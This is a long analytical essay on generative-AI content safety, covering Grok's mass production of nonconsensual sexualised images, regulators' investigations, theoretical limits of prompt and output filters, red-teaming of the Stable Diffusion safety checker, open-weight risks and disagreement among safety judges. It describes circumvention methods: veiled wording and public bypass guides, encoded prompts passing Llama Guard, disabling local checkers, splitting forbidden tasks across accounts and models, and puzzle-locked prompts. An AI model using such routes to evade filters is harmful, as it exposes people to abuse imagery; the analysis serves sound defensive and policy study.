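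Even with these reservations, the scale shows how much harm casual misusers can do. Suppose, generously to the critics, that a safeguard should have stopped all 3 million pictures. One that failed 1% of the time would have let through 30,000 in 11 days, but it would have prevented the other 2.97 million without needing to withstand expert attacks.

### What changed after the outcry

X's first step, on 8 January, was to limit Grok's image creation to users who paid for certain premium features. The number of images then fell significantly, according to Conger and colleagues. A paywall raises the attacker's cost from nothing to the price of a subscription. That puts off many people who were joining in for fun, but a subscriber could keep making the same requests.

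On 14 January X added technical restrictions and said nobody could now use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The January measures included a geoblock that switched the feature off where it was illegal, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. The geoblock depends on the user's location, but the person in the picture may live somewhere else.

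These measures worked in part. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sampled images of children were still online on 15 January.

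After the restrictions, nine Reuters reporters tested Grok by uploading fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asking for sexualised versions. Grok produced them for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Grok produced such images even when users said explicitly that the person had not consented. At the mid-January success rate of 82%, a second try already raises the chance of success to about 97%, so there is little point in calculating the effect of a hundred.

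In June *WIRED* found dozens of sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website, including the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some were obviously artificial and others looked like photographs. Some of the material disappeared after the magazine asked about it. By then users had changed their methods. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) describes people using veiled wording instead of direct requests, and Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly. Some of the people who had casually misused Grok in January had started to behave like attackers, using instructions that others had written.

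### A bug or a decision?

In a post on 14 January, Musk wrote that he was not aware of "any naked underage images" made by Grok, that Grok produced images only when users asked, and that it would refuse anything illegal. He added that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes lead to something unexpected, in which case the company would fix the bug immediately.

This is an account in security terms, with an attacker, a vulnerability and a patch. It fits some of what *WIRED* found in June, when users were disguising their requests. It describes early January poorly, because the requests were then in plain English and Grok's own account was publishing the results. X's measures of 14 January also look more like a new rule than a patch, since the company said it would no longer allow a kind of picture it had been producing in bulk.

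Musk denied only that Grok had produced images of naked children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted sexualised images, many of which could show people in swimwear, so its findings don't refute him. Several lawsuits make more serious allegations. *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) reports a woman's allegation that Grok used pictures of her abuse to generate new illegal images. Court documents described in *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (Tech Times UK, 2026) allege that xAI deliberately built the chatbot to produce explicit material because it would keep users engaged. The plaintiffs still have to prove these claims.

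Critics blame the company's choices. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, writes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built", for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. According to internal documents she cites, reported by the *Washington Post*, the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three members for most of 2025. She also points out that xAI advertised a "spicy" mode. The mode shows that the company decided to allow some sexual content, but it doesn't establish that anyone decided to allow sexual pictures of people who had not agreed to them.

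The public evidence doesn't settle whether xAI removed safeguards or never built them, or whether either is true of every safeguard. These are different accusations, because removal would mean that someone at xAI switched off a working protection, while a company that never built one might have been reckless or merely slow. The January flood is compatible with both explanations, but it is much harder to reconcile with clever users defeating a working safeguard.

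If xAI had placed no restriction on generating images that undress strangers, the many such images users made in January would fall outside NIST's category of "misuse enablement", because the users would have had no restriction to get around.

### What the regulators have established

Ofcom, the British regulator of online services, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom (2026) set out to examine whether X had assessed the risks before making significant changes to its service, taken appropriate steps to keep illegal images from users, and removed them swiftly once it knew about them. These questions all concern the provider's preparations, so X could fail on each of them even if every user who asked for an illegal picture was breaking the law, and even if some of them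 used real jailbreaks.

The investigation does not cover everything that Grok made. In February, Ofcom explained that the law broadly applies to content that users share with each other or find through a search, so the regulator could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service, where a user may talk only to the chatbot. Ofcom also announced its own tests that month. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a regulation tracker, records a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok in February and March, in which researchers used accounts and devices controlled by Ofcom.

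On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that unverified accounts could sometimes reach pornography on X, but X had corrected this problem, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the official case page, records no finding that X broke the law. Before making one, Ofcom must issue a provisional notice and let X respond. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

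The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission wrote in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risks "seem to have materialised", which is a reason to investigate, not a verdict. It is asking whether X properly assessed and limited the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether X submitted a risk report first. The case was still undecided on 3 December, the week a separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

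Canada's privacy commissioner has come closest to supporting the critics. InternetUA reports that in June the commissioner preliminarily concluded that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by not building in adequate safeguards from the start. The commissioner had also not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions were effective. The conclusion could change, but it comes from an official inquiry and concerns an omission by the provider.

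X had already assessed some of these dangers. The Digital Services Act requires it to publish a risk report every year, and Vergnolle read the three it had produced. In one, X calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area", concludes that its controls are managing the risk, and classes the spread of such material as a "low risk item". X did not assess Grok in any of the three reports.

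## Where is the boundary to defend?

Ofcom's legal powers over Grok cover pictures that people share, but not pictures that the chatbot makes for one user. Computer security long relied on a boundary too. Alper Kerman, a security engineer, writes in NIST's *Zero Trust Cybersecurity* that organisations used to put a "digital fence" around their networks and check outsiders at a single point of entry. Staff and data were inside this perimeter.

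A developer who wants to defend a boundary around a generative model has to decide what it should enclose. This is difficult because an output's harm may depend on information the model never receives, and users can assemble forbidden content from permitted pieces. Anyone who downloads the weights can also run the model without the developer's filters.

### What the model is not told

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or attachment. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI safety is not a model property* that the email is often an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page or the attachment, which the model never receives. To make a model refuse every phishing request, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails.

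This argument holds even without jailbreaks. The phisher asks for an email and gets one while every safeguard works as designed. Someone spreading disinformation can likewise ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety depends on the setting in which people use a model, so, with a few exceptions, nobody can determine whether a model is safe by examining the model alone.

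The same problem affects any filter that receives only the prompt and the output. Suppose a woman and a stranger each upload the same photograph of her and ask for the same nude version. The filter receives identical information and gives the same verdict both times, so it either wrongly allows the stranger's request or wrongly blocks the woman's. More training can't remove the error, because neither the prompt nor the picture shows whether she consented.

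Narayanan and Kapoor first listed NCII among the few kinds of content that are harmful in any context, then corrected their essay after a reader pointed out that a model lacks the information to determine whether a request is consensual. They still think it is reasonable for developers to refuse all nudes, as many do, because wrongly refusing and wrongly complying have different consequences here than they do for email.

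A simple formula captures the choice. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *D* the damage from granting a harmful one, and *B* the benefit of granting a harmless one. Refusing every request is better than granting every request when

*hD* > (1 − *h*)*B*.

If one email request in 1,000 comes from a phisher, *D* must be more than 999 times *B* for a blanket refusal to be worthwhile. If half the people who ask for a nude version of a photograph lack consent, *D* only has to exceed *B*. These shares are invented, but they show how a developer could sensibly refuse all requests for nude versions of photographs and still allow requests for emails.

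A user can supply some of the missing context, but the model then has to rely on the word of the person it may need to refuse. If the user admits that the woman has not agreed, the model has a good reason to refuse, but a claim that she has agreed is little reason to comply, because a liar would say the same. In January, Grok produced sexualised pictures for Reuters reporters even after they told it that the subject did not consent, so missing context can't excuse that failure.

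Narayanan and Kapoor made an exception for CSAM because it is harmful regardless of what anyone does with it. A developer can judge it from the output alone, but may still struggle to enforce that judgment inside the model. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tests one defense, removing pictures of children from an image model's training data. It defines security as a game, as cryptographers do, specifying what an adversary may do and what counts as winning. The paper uses pictures of a child wearing glasses as an ethical stand-in for CSAM. Existing detectors could not find every child in a training set, and when even a small percentage of the pictures remained, an adversary needed only a few more queries than with an unfiltered model.

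In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) disagrees with the essay's title. O'Keefe argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusal training has its uses, and mainly ask whether anyone can judge safety from the model alone. O'Keefe asks whether changing a model can make people safer, which it could do even if no one can judge safety that way.

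O'Brien and colleagues filtered a model's training data. Their work supports O'Keefe's position, because the protection stays in the weights when they are distributed. Rathi and Radford found that filtering individual tokens became more effective as models grew. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that the filter O'Brien and colleagues used earlier discarded many harmless documents. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that safeguards inside a model would produce this kind of error, because harmful and harmless uses draw on the same material.

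One proposal is to put most defences where attackers use the outputs. Against phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which check links that the model never received. This advice suits phishing better than intimate pictures. A phishing email does no damage until somebody follows the link, so a scanner has time to block it. A nude picture of a stranger can hurt her as soon as anyone else sees it, and a platform that scans uploads can only limit how far it spreads.

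### Forbidden content from permitted pieces

Even when the harm lies in the text itself, a filter has to recognise it. In *Position: Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argue that no filter outside the model that tries to block text according to its meaning can guarantee success.

Language models write code, and a developer may want a filter that blocks malware. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose someone adds a forbidden action to a harmless program, to run after the program finishes. The new program does harm only if the original one finishes. A filter that was always right about such programs could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan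 Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

Rice's theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real machines, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. It also concerns a filter that never makes a mistake and always gives an answer. A practical filter can block any program it fails to understand, and virus scanners are useful although they miss some viruses. Glukhov and colleagues prove a result about descriptions of programs, though they summarise it as one about text in general. The theorem has no bearing on a nude picture, because a picture isn't a program.

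Their next result covers text of limited length. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible rewriting to its answer, such as encryption, and that the user may know how to undo it. A disguised bomb recipe is as dangerous to give that user as the plain one, so the definition requires a filter to block both. For any harmless sentence, some reversible rewriting turns a forbidden answer into that sentence. A filter that reads only the output can't detect whether the user asked for that rewriting, so it must block the sentence. Because this holds for every sentence, the filter has to permit everything or nothing.

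The proof allows rewritings that would be useless in practice. Two people could agree that "The train leaves at noon" stands for a particular bomb recipe, but somebody must already have the recipe to write that code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would need a general method that works on answers he hasn't seen. The disguised text would then often look strange, and a company could block text that its filter can't read, though this would inconvenience some legitimate users. Glukhov and colleagues also say that the strict result wouldn't apply to a filter that considers the prompt and the output together.

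Their argument about assembly is closer to what attackers do. A user asks for the parts of something forbidden in separate conversations, then puts them together himself. In their example, each function of a malicious program has ordinary uses, so a filter can judge every part correctly and still fail to prevent the harm. They trace the idea to Isaac Asimov, who described robots each taking an apparently innocent step in a poisoning. The hackers Anthropic caught in 2025 divided their work similarly.

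Glukhov and colleagues take this to the extreme of a filter that permits only two different outputs. In principle, a user could still recover a forbidden text by having each answer reveal one binary digit of it. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight digits per character, would take 16,000 answers. The filter would fail, but a company that counted requests should notice long before the user recovered the whole page.

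The user must also know how the parts fit together. A model that prints single letters reveals nothing, because anyone who can arrange the letters into a recipe already has the recipe. Assembly therefore saves a skilled person labour more than it helps a novice. This is some reassurance to a developer worried about amateurs with biological weapons, but less to one worried about malware, which many people know how to put together.

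An image model can itself combine different kinds of pictures from its training data, each of which may be lawful on its own. In 2022, Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, removed nude pictures from the training data for version 2, and many users protested. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, replied that no critic could explain why it would make sense to publish a model that included both sexual content and images of children, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*.

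Glukhov and colleagues suggest getting a guarantee by permitting only outputs from an approved list, which would reduce the model to a large lookup table. They also adapt access control, which limits the data that each user or program may reach, to keep untrusted inputs away from a model's tools. This can protect something that has an owner, such as an email account or a database, but it doesn't prevent a user from reading a harmful answer he asked for.

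### Can a cheap filter guard an expensive model?

Companies usually want their filters to be much smaller than the models they check, because a large filter would slow down every answer. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that this difference in computing power limits what a filter can do. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which a person can create quickly but nobody else can solve without a set amount of computation.

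One such puzzle asks the solver to square a number *r* repeatedly, *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. With *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 77, ten squarings give 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can use those factors to reduce the calculation to 2⁴ = 16. With a much larger *n* and *t*, the solver has to work for as long as the maker chose. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

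The theorem about prompt filters assumes that suitable puzzles of this kind exist. Under that assumption, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a way to generate adversarial prompts that make it produce harmful output. No filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish these prompts from the innocent ones. Each adversarial prompt looks innocent but contains a harmful request locked in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't.

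Ball and colleagues designed the model in their theorem to find such puzzles, solve them and follow the instructions inside, and they don't prove that any company's model behaves this way. The theorem shows that no filter can work for every possible model if it uses little compute and has no access to the model's weights. This matters to a regulator that wants to put an outside filter on models it can't inspect, and Ball and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to the weights. A developer that hosts its own model already has that access and can build a filter that uses the model's internal activations, which the theorem doesn't cover.

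Ball and colleagues prove that an output filter may fail even if it has more computing power than the model. For any model and prompt, there is a second model of similar speed, and a measure of harm, such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's ordinary ones. Computing this measure may take far longer than the model or the filter is allowed to run. The measure represents damage that becomes clear only when people act on an output, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so this theorem is a poor argument against a nudity detector.

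They also ran small experiments on two published filters, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma. They sent 1,097 jailbreak prompts through each filter to models fine-tuned to answer harmful questions, then used the same filter to check the answers. Llama Guard let through 34% of the prompts and, depending on the model, 59% to 67% of the resulting answers, so 20% to 23% of attempts passed both checks. For ShieldGemma, 66% to 71% passed both. Encoding the prompts raised the share that passed Llama Guard's prompt check from 34% to between 66% and 88%.

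These figures count every answer that passed, including any that were harmless. They show that two small filters were weak, even without encoded prompts, but they are little evidence about larger filters trained for one kind of harm. The experiment also used the same filter for both layers, so a gap in its training could affect both checks. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. The theorems don't establish this, because they concern the worst possible model rather than the one a company runs.

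### When the user controls the filter

Everything so far has assumed that the developer decides whether a filter runs. Stability AI gave up that control in August 2022, when it published the first version of Stable Diffusion for anyone to download. Twelve days earlier, it had announced a controlled release to researchers. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) reports that the developers added the model's safety checker three days before the public release.

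The checker examined each finished picture. Another program, CLIP, turned the picture into a list of numbers *v*, and the checker compared *v* with 17 stored lists, *c*₁ to *c*₁₇, each standing for a forbidden concept. It blacked out the picture if

cos(*v*, *c*ₖ) > *τ*ₖ for any *k*.

The cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, and *τ*ₖ is the limit for concept *k*. Three further concepts, all depictions of children, made the checker stricter by lowering the limits. This was a simple attempt to handle combinations, since a picture could be acceptable with an adult but forbidden with a child.

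The developers had published the stored numbers but not the words behind them. Rando, Paleka and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, so the checker did not screen for violence or gore, including violence against children. The developers said they had hidden the words to spare users from explicit language. The researchers thought this a valid concern but preferred open documentation, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. People building on the model could then see what the checker missed and add their own protections.

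Better documentation would have helped those people but would not have constrained anyone else. The checker was a separate step that ran after the model had made the picture. In the public release both ran on the user's computer, so anyone who didn't want the checker could leave it out. Casper and colleagues consider such filters valuable to release alongside open-weight models, but "trivial" to disable. A company that builds a drawing app for children will keep the filter because it wants the protection, while someone who wants forbidden pictures has no reason to keep it.

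Publishing a model's weights doesn't always end outside control of the model, because many people use open-weight models through websites that other companies run. Whether outside control remains depends on who operates the computer running the model.

| Safeguard | Developer hosts the model | Another company hosts it | User runs it at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output filters | Developer decides | Host decides | User decides |
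| Account monitoring | Developer | Host | Nobody |
| Later changes to the weights | Developer | Host | User |
| Filtered training data | Stays in place | Stays in place | Stays in place unless the user retrains |

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore suggest that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This would restore a boundary at each host, but it wouldn't cover people who run models at home. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes downloaded models as beyond the developer's visibility and influence, which makes every step before release more important. A developer can't recall the copies, and white-box tests of unlearning have shown that a determined user can undo it with little work.

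Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that developers of open-weight models must set their margin of safety differently because they can't rely on safeguards added at deployment.

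The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work that found a substantial marginal risk from open models for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). A company could use the same idea to excuse each new release by pointing out that slightly weaker models are already available, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

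### Security without a perimeter

A security engineer could fairly object that her field stopped relying on perimeters years ago. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) write in *Zero Trust Architecture*, the American government's guide to the subject, that a modern organisation has "no single, easily identified perimeter". Its staff work from home, and its data sits on other companies' computers. The Jericho Forum was already publicising this problem in 2004, and the analyst John Kindervag later named the alternative zero trust.

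A theft of records from the US Office of Personnel Management, disclosed in 2015, showed the danger of trusting everyone inside a network. According to NIST, hackers entered with stolen credentials and moved from one system to another, exposing an estimated 22.1 million records. Rose and colleagues compare the older approach to network security to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and then mix freely in the terminal. Under zero trust, an organisation controls access to each resource separately. It considers who is asking, what device they are using and how they have behaved recently, and grants only the access that the task requires.

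The lack of a boundary doesn't by itself make security methods a poor fit for content safety. But zero trust relies instead on knowing who may use what, which doesn't settle whether a picture is harmful. Rose and colleagues also say that their principles do not apply to anonymous public services, and that an organisation can impose only some of its policies on registered customers.

Zero trust is more useful against a group like Storm-2139, which used other people's credentials to access Microsoft's image generators. Stronger checks on those accounts would have protected both the account holders and the women in the pictures, but they would not have stopped a customer from making the same pictures with his own account.

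For a hosted model, defence in depth and monitoring can make up for part of what individual filters lack. O'Brien and colleagues write that suppressing knowledge after training could plausibly work only where people reach the model through interfaces that the developer monitors. Every request to a hosted model passes through the company's computers, so the company can combine evidence that no single filter has. For example, it can notice hundreds of requests for similar persuasive emails to employees of the same bank, even if each request looks normal on its own.

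Narayanan and Kapoor think monitoring accounts for misuse is a much easier technical problem than teaching a model to judge each request. An analyst can take time to study an account's whole history and, if an attack has already happened, use it as evidence of the user's intent. The threat of suspension or prosecution may also deter some people. Narayanan and Kapoor added in 2024 that companies had published too little for outsiders to know how well monitoring worked. Later threat reports haven't settled the question, because they cover only the misuse that companies caught.

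Monitoring suits harms that take many requests or some time to develop, such as a phishing campaign or a harmful program assembled from parts. It is less useful when one request is enough. By the time an analyst notices that a user has generated a nude image of a classmate, the user already has the picture, and closing the account can only protect other people. The company has to block the picture before delivery, but its filter still has no information about whether the person pictured consented. The company can refuse all requests of this kind or ask for proof that the user is the person in the photograph.

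A company can also connect pieces only if it receives all of them. Glukhov and colleagues note that a user can spread his requests across several accounts or use publicly available models for some of them. He might ask a hosted model for the difficult but innocent-looking parts and use an open-weight model at home for the part the hosted one would refuse. The company's records would then contain only ordinary requests.

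## Who decides which outputs count as harmful?

Anyone who filters pictures, reviews accounts or tests a safeguard needs a rule for deciding which outputs are harmful. In the jailbreak formula, that rule is a judge, *J*, that returns 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. When researchers remove nudity from image models, *J* is usually NudeNet, an open-source detector, and the researcher who sets it up decides what counts as a failure.

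### From a dispute to a number

NudeNet detects body parts in a picture and gives each one a label, such as "exposed belly" or "exposed female breast", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It has no label for art, medicine or indecency. The researcher chooses which labels count as nudity and how high the score must be. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), the paper that introduced ESD, counted nine of NudeNet's 16 labels as nudity, all for exposed parts. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) also counts nine, including feet, armpits and bellies.

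These choices have a large effect on the results. Three papers counted the exposed body parts that the unaltered Stable Diffusion v1.4 produced from the I2P prompts. Xiong and colleagues included armpits, bellies and feet, set the threshold at 0.6, and found 751. *HOSE* (2026) included them too but set the threshold at 0.7, and found 560. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) left them out, set the threshold at 0.75, and found 209. Something else must also have differed between the experiments, since *HOSE* found more exposed buttocks than Xiong and colleagues did at a lower threshold. Readers therefore can't compare counts across these papers.

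The list of labels can change which defence scores better. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison, Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers generation away from unwanted concepts, left 149 exposed body parts and UCE left 165. But 70 of the 149 and 106 of the 165 were armpits, bellies and feet. Without those, UCE left fewer, 59 against 79. Both totals also count a bare foot the same as bare genitals, which hardly anyone judging the pictures would do.

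Researchers often take the threshold from earlier work. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses 0.45 for Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.6 for the newer FLUX, in each case to match a previous paper. This makes the comparison within each experiment fair, but a threshold chosen for one study then becomes the working definition of nudity for the next. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 because NudeNet produces many false alarms at lower thresholds.

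*GEM* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.6 to score its defence, but puts a black box over any printed example picture that scores 0.2 or more, to spare readers distress. A picture can therefore count as safe in the results and still be covered. Both thresholds are reasonable, because the lower one reduces the chance that readers see a harmful picture, and the higher one limits the false alarms that would distort the results.

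*VisualErase* (2026) gives the clearest evidence of how much depends on the judge, because it scores the same pictures in two ways. The first uses NudeNet with a threshold of 0.45. The second uses a written rule that counts an attack as successful only if female breasts, genitals, an anus or bare buttocks are recognisable. Swimwear, underwear, male chests and anything behind a strong blur don't count. To apply the rule automatically, the paper combines NudeNet's scores with answers from LlavaGuard, a model that answers questions about pictures.

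The original model produced nudity for 94.1% of the ordinary test prompts according to NudeNet, but for 35.6% according to the written rule. After erasure, a prompt attack succeeded in 36 of 118 cases according to NudeNet and in none according to the rule. The researchers' published examples of false alarms include armour, puppets, blurred patches and male torsos. The puppets are plainly errors, but NudeNet has a label for a bare male chest, which the researchers had decided not to count.

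The written rule also improved the ranking of the researchers' own method, *VisualErase*. By NudeNet's count, three rival methods resisted that attack better, but by the rule *VisualErase* tied for first. Against another attack, which starts from recovered noise, it came first by a wide margin on both measures, so that result doesn't depend on the definition. But the rule missed four of the 19 nude pictures in the set the researchers used to tune it, so a score of zero doesn't guarantee that no nudity remained.

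NudeNet itself misses far more than that. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, ran it on labelled pictures from three sources. When it reported nudity, it was right about 99% of the time, but it found only 50% to 57% of the nude pictures. Q16, a more general detector of inappropriate images, found fewer than 6% of the nude pictures made by Stable Diffusion. NudeNet's 99% is hard to reconcile with its false alarms on armour and puppets, unless erased models produce odd, half-formed bodies that ordinary test pictures don't contain. A low threshold would also add false alarms. In either case, a detector that did well on one set of pictures may do badly on the output of a defence.

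### When the defence uses the judge

Suppose a company runs *J* on every picture and replaces any that *J* calls harmful with a blank one. A tester then scores the service with the same *J*. For every prompt *p*, the result is

*J*(delivered picture) = 0,

so the attack success rate is zero however poor *J* is. If the model makes 1,000 nude pictures and *J* recognises 550 of them, users receive 450 nude pictures from a service with a perfect score. Rando and colleagues make this point about language models, whose developers may use the same model to filter answers and to grade the filter.

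Xiong and colleagues came close to this arrangement. Their method can check each finished picture with NudeNet and, if it detects an exposed body part, generate the picture again with stronger erasure. They also used NudeNet to count the exposed body parts that remained, and found 47 without the check and 1 with it. Part of the improvement is probably real, because for objects such as cats and trucks they used one detector for the check and an unrelated one for the scoring, and the failure rate still fell from 4% to 1.5%. But they had no independent measure for nudity, so we can infer little from the count of 1 about pictures that NudeNet would have missed both times.

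Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, also use an automatic classifier while training their defence, to find the random starting points from which the erased concept still appears. They point out that most scores hide another choice, because researchers often generate only one picture per prompt, from a fixed random starting point. When Komaei Koma and colleagues took prompts that had passed this test and changed only the starting point, the erased concept came back in up to 55% of the pictures, depending on the method. Testers therefore also need a rule for how many pictures to generate from a prompt before calling it safe.

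Even an independent judge can overrate a defence. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* warns that a method may score well because its pictures are too degraded for any detector to find a body in them. *GEM* uses a Google language model to decide whether protected characters such as Pikachu have been removed, and instructs it to answer no if unsure. If the question is whether the character is present, every doubtful picture counts as a success for the defence.

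Text is similarly hard to judge. Early jailbreak researchers judged attacks by searching each answer for particular phrases. Rando and colleagues report that many language models used as judges still count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. People without expert knowledge also struggle, since they can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

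*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models built to recognise harmful text. On 180 examples from BeaverTails, a collection that people had labelled for safety, the models agreed with the labels between 18% and 80% of the time. Three versions of one Google model, from smallest to largest, scored 43%, 18% and 53%. A developer who measured a defence with only one of the nine models could therefore get a very different result depending on which one they chose.

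### What people say when someone asks them

Human labels are the usual standard for checking an automated judge, but people also disagree with each other. The DICES dataset (2023) contains chatbot conversations rated for safety by people of varied backgrounds. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, extended this approach to generated images in the DIVE dataset.

The study's 637 raters came from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. They rated 1,000 prompt-picture pairs that participants in an earlier contest had submitted as unsafe. Of these, 300 concerned sexual content, 250 violence and 450 bias, such as stereotypes about a religion. Between 20 and 30 people rated each pair twice on a five-point scale, for how harmful they found it and for how harmful they thought others would find it.

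Agreement among the raters was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This overstates how much people disagree about generated pictures in general, because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately favoured pairs that had divided five trained raters in the contest. It is better evidence about the hard cases, which a policy has to settle.

Raters' backgrounds explained some of the disagreement. The probability that a randomly chosen woman gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man was 0.55. The probability that a Black rater scored higher than a White rater was 0.57, and between the youngest and oldest raters it was 0.503, or almost even. Some narrower groups had more distinctive views, and the youngest Black raters agreed with each other noticeably more than with everybody else. Still, a probability of 0.57 leaves a great deal of disagreement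 within each group, so a company can't resolve the disagreement by adding one rater from each.

The choice of raters could nevertheless change a verdict. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five, about as many people as most safety evaluations use. All the panels would have followed the same procedure. But of the 450 bias pairs, a panel of only South Asian, only Latinx or only Black raters would probably have flagged 24 to 28 (about one in 17) that a panel of everyone else would have passed.

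The study also compared three existing judges: the majority vote of the contest's trained raters and two automatic classifiers. All three rated 51% of the pairs safe and 9% unsafe, and they disagreed on the remaining 40%. All three rated 17% of the sexual pairs unsafe, compared with 8% of the violent pairs and under 4% of the bias pairs. The study's own raters often found harm in bias pairs that these judges had passed, so judges who agree that a picture is safe may all be missing the same harm.

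Asking a language model to imitate the missing raters did not work well. Rastogi and colleagues gave a small model the gender, age band and ethnicity of each group and asked it to rate the pictures from that viewpoint. Its ratings correlated with the real people's at only about 0.23. Larger models may do better, but a company would need ratings from real people to find out.

A written policy can produce much more agreement. Suleymanov and colleagues had three people label chatbot answers according to a published policy from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and the labellers' agreement was 0.786. The gap between that figure and the 0.24 is only suggestive, because the 0.786 comes from a different statistic and easier material. But it fits the difference between the tasks, since the three labellers decided whether an answer broke an existing rule, while Rastogi and colleagues asked people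 how harmful a picture was. Agreement about whether an answer breaks a rule doesn't show that the rule is a good one.

### Some harms are less disputed than others

How closely content safety resembles a security problem depends partly on how many people accept the rule being enforced. The table lists five kinds of output from least to most disputed. The order is a rough judgement based on laws and company practice, because nobody has measured agreement on all five in the same way.

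| Output | What most people accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Nobody should make or share it | Drawings of children who don't exist |
| Sexual images of real adults without consent | The picture harms the person in it | How revealing a picture has to be |
| Nudity in art | Adults may look at it | Whether a general-purpose model should draw it |
| Political satire | People may mock the powerful | When mockery becomes insult or deception |
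| An artist's style | Copying a particular painting can be illegal | Whether imitating a style harms anyone |

Researchers often test the top and bottom of this list in the same way. *HOSE* does separate them, calling the removal of nudity and violence "security-oriented" and the removal of styles and objects "application-oriented". But *VisualErase* attacks a model from which Van Gogh's style has been erased and reports an attack success rate, just as it does for nudity. Van Gogh's paintings are long out of copyright, so the "attacker" in this experiment recovers a style that anyone may lawfully imitate. The experiment is a good way to study how erasure works, but calling it an attack makes the erasure look like a defence against a wrong.

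Laws differ between countries even near the top of the table. In Britain it is a crime to possess certain sexual drawings of imaginary children, whereas Japan's ban on possession does not cover comics and animation. Further down, the differences are larger. Americans can legally mock their president, however crudely, but in Thailand people can go to prison for up to 15 years for insulting the king. Germany bans most public displays of the swastika, with exceptions for purposes such as art and teaching, while the United States generally protects them as speech.

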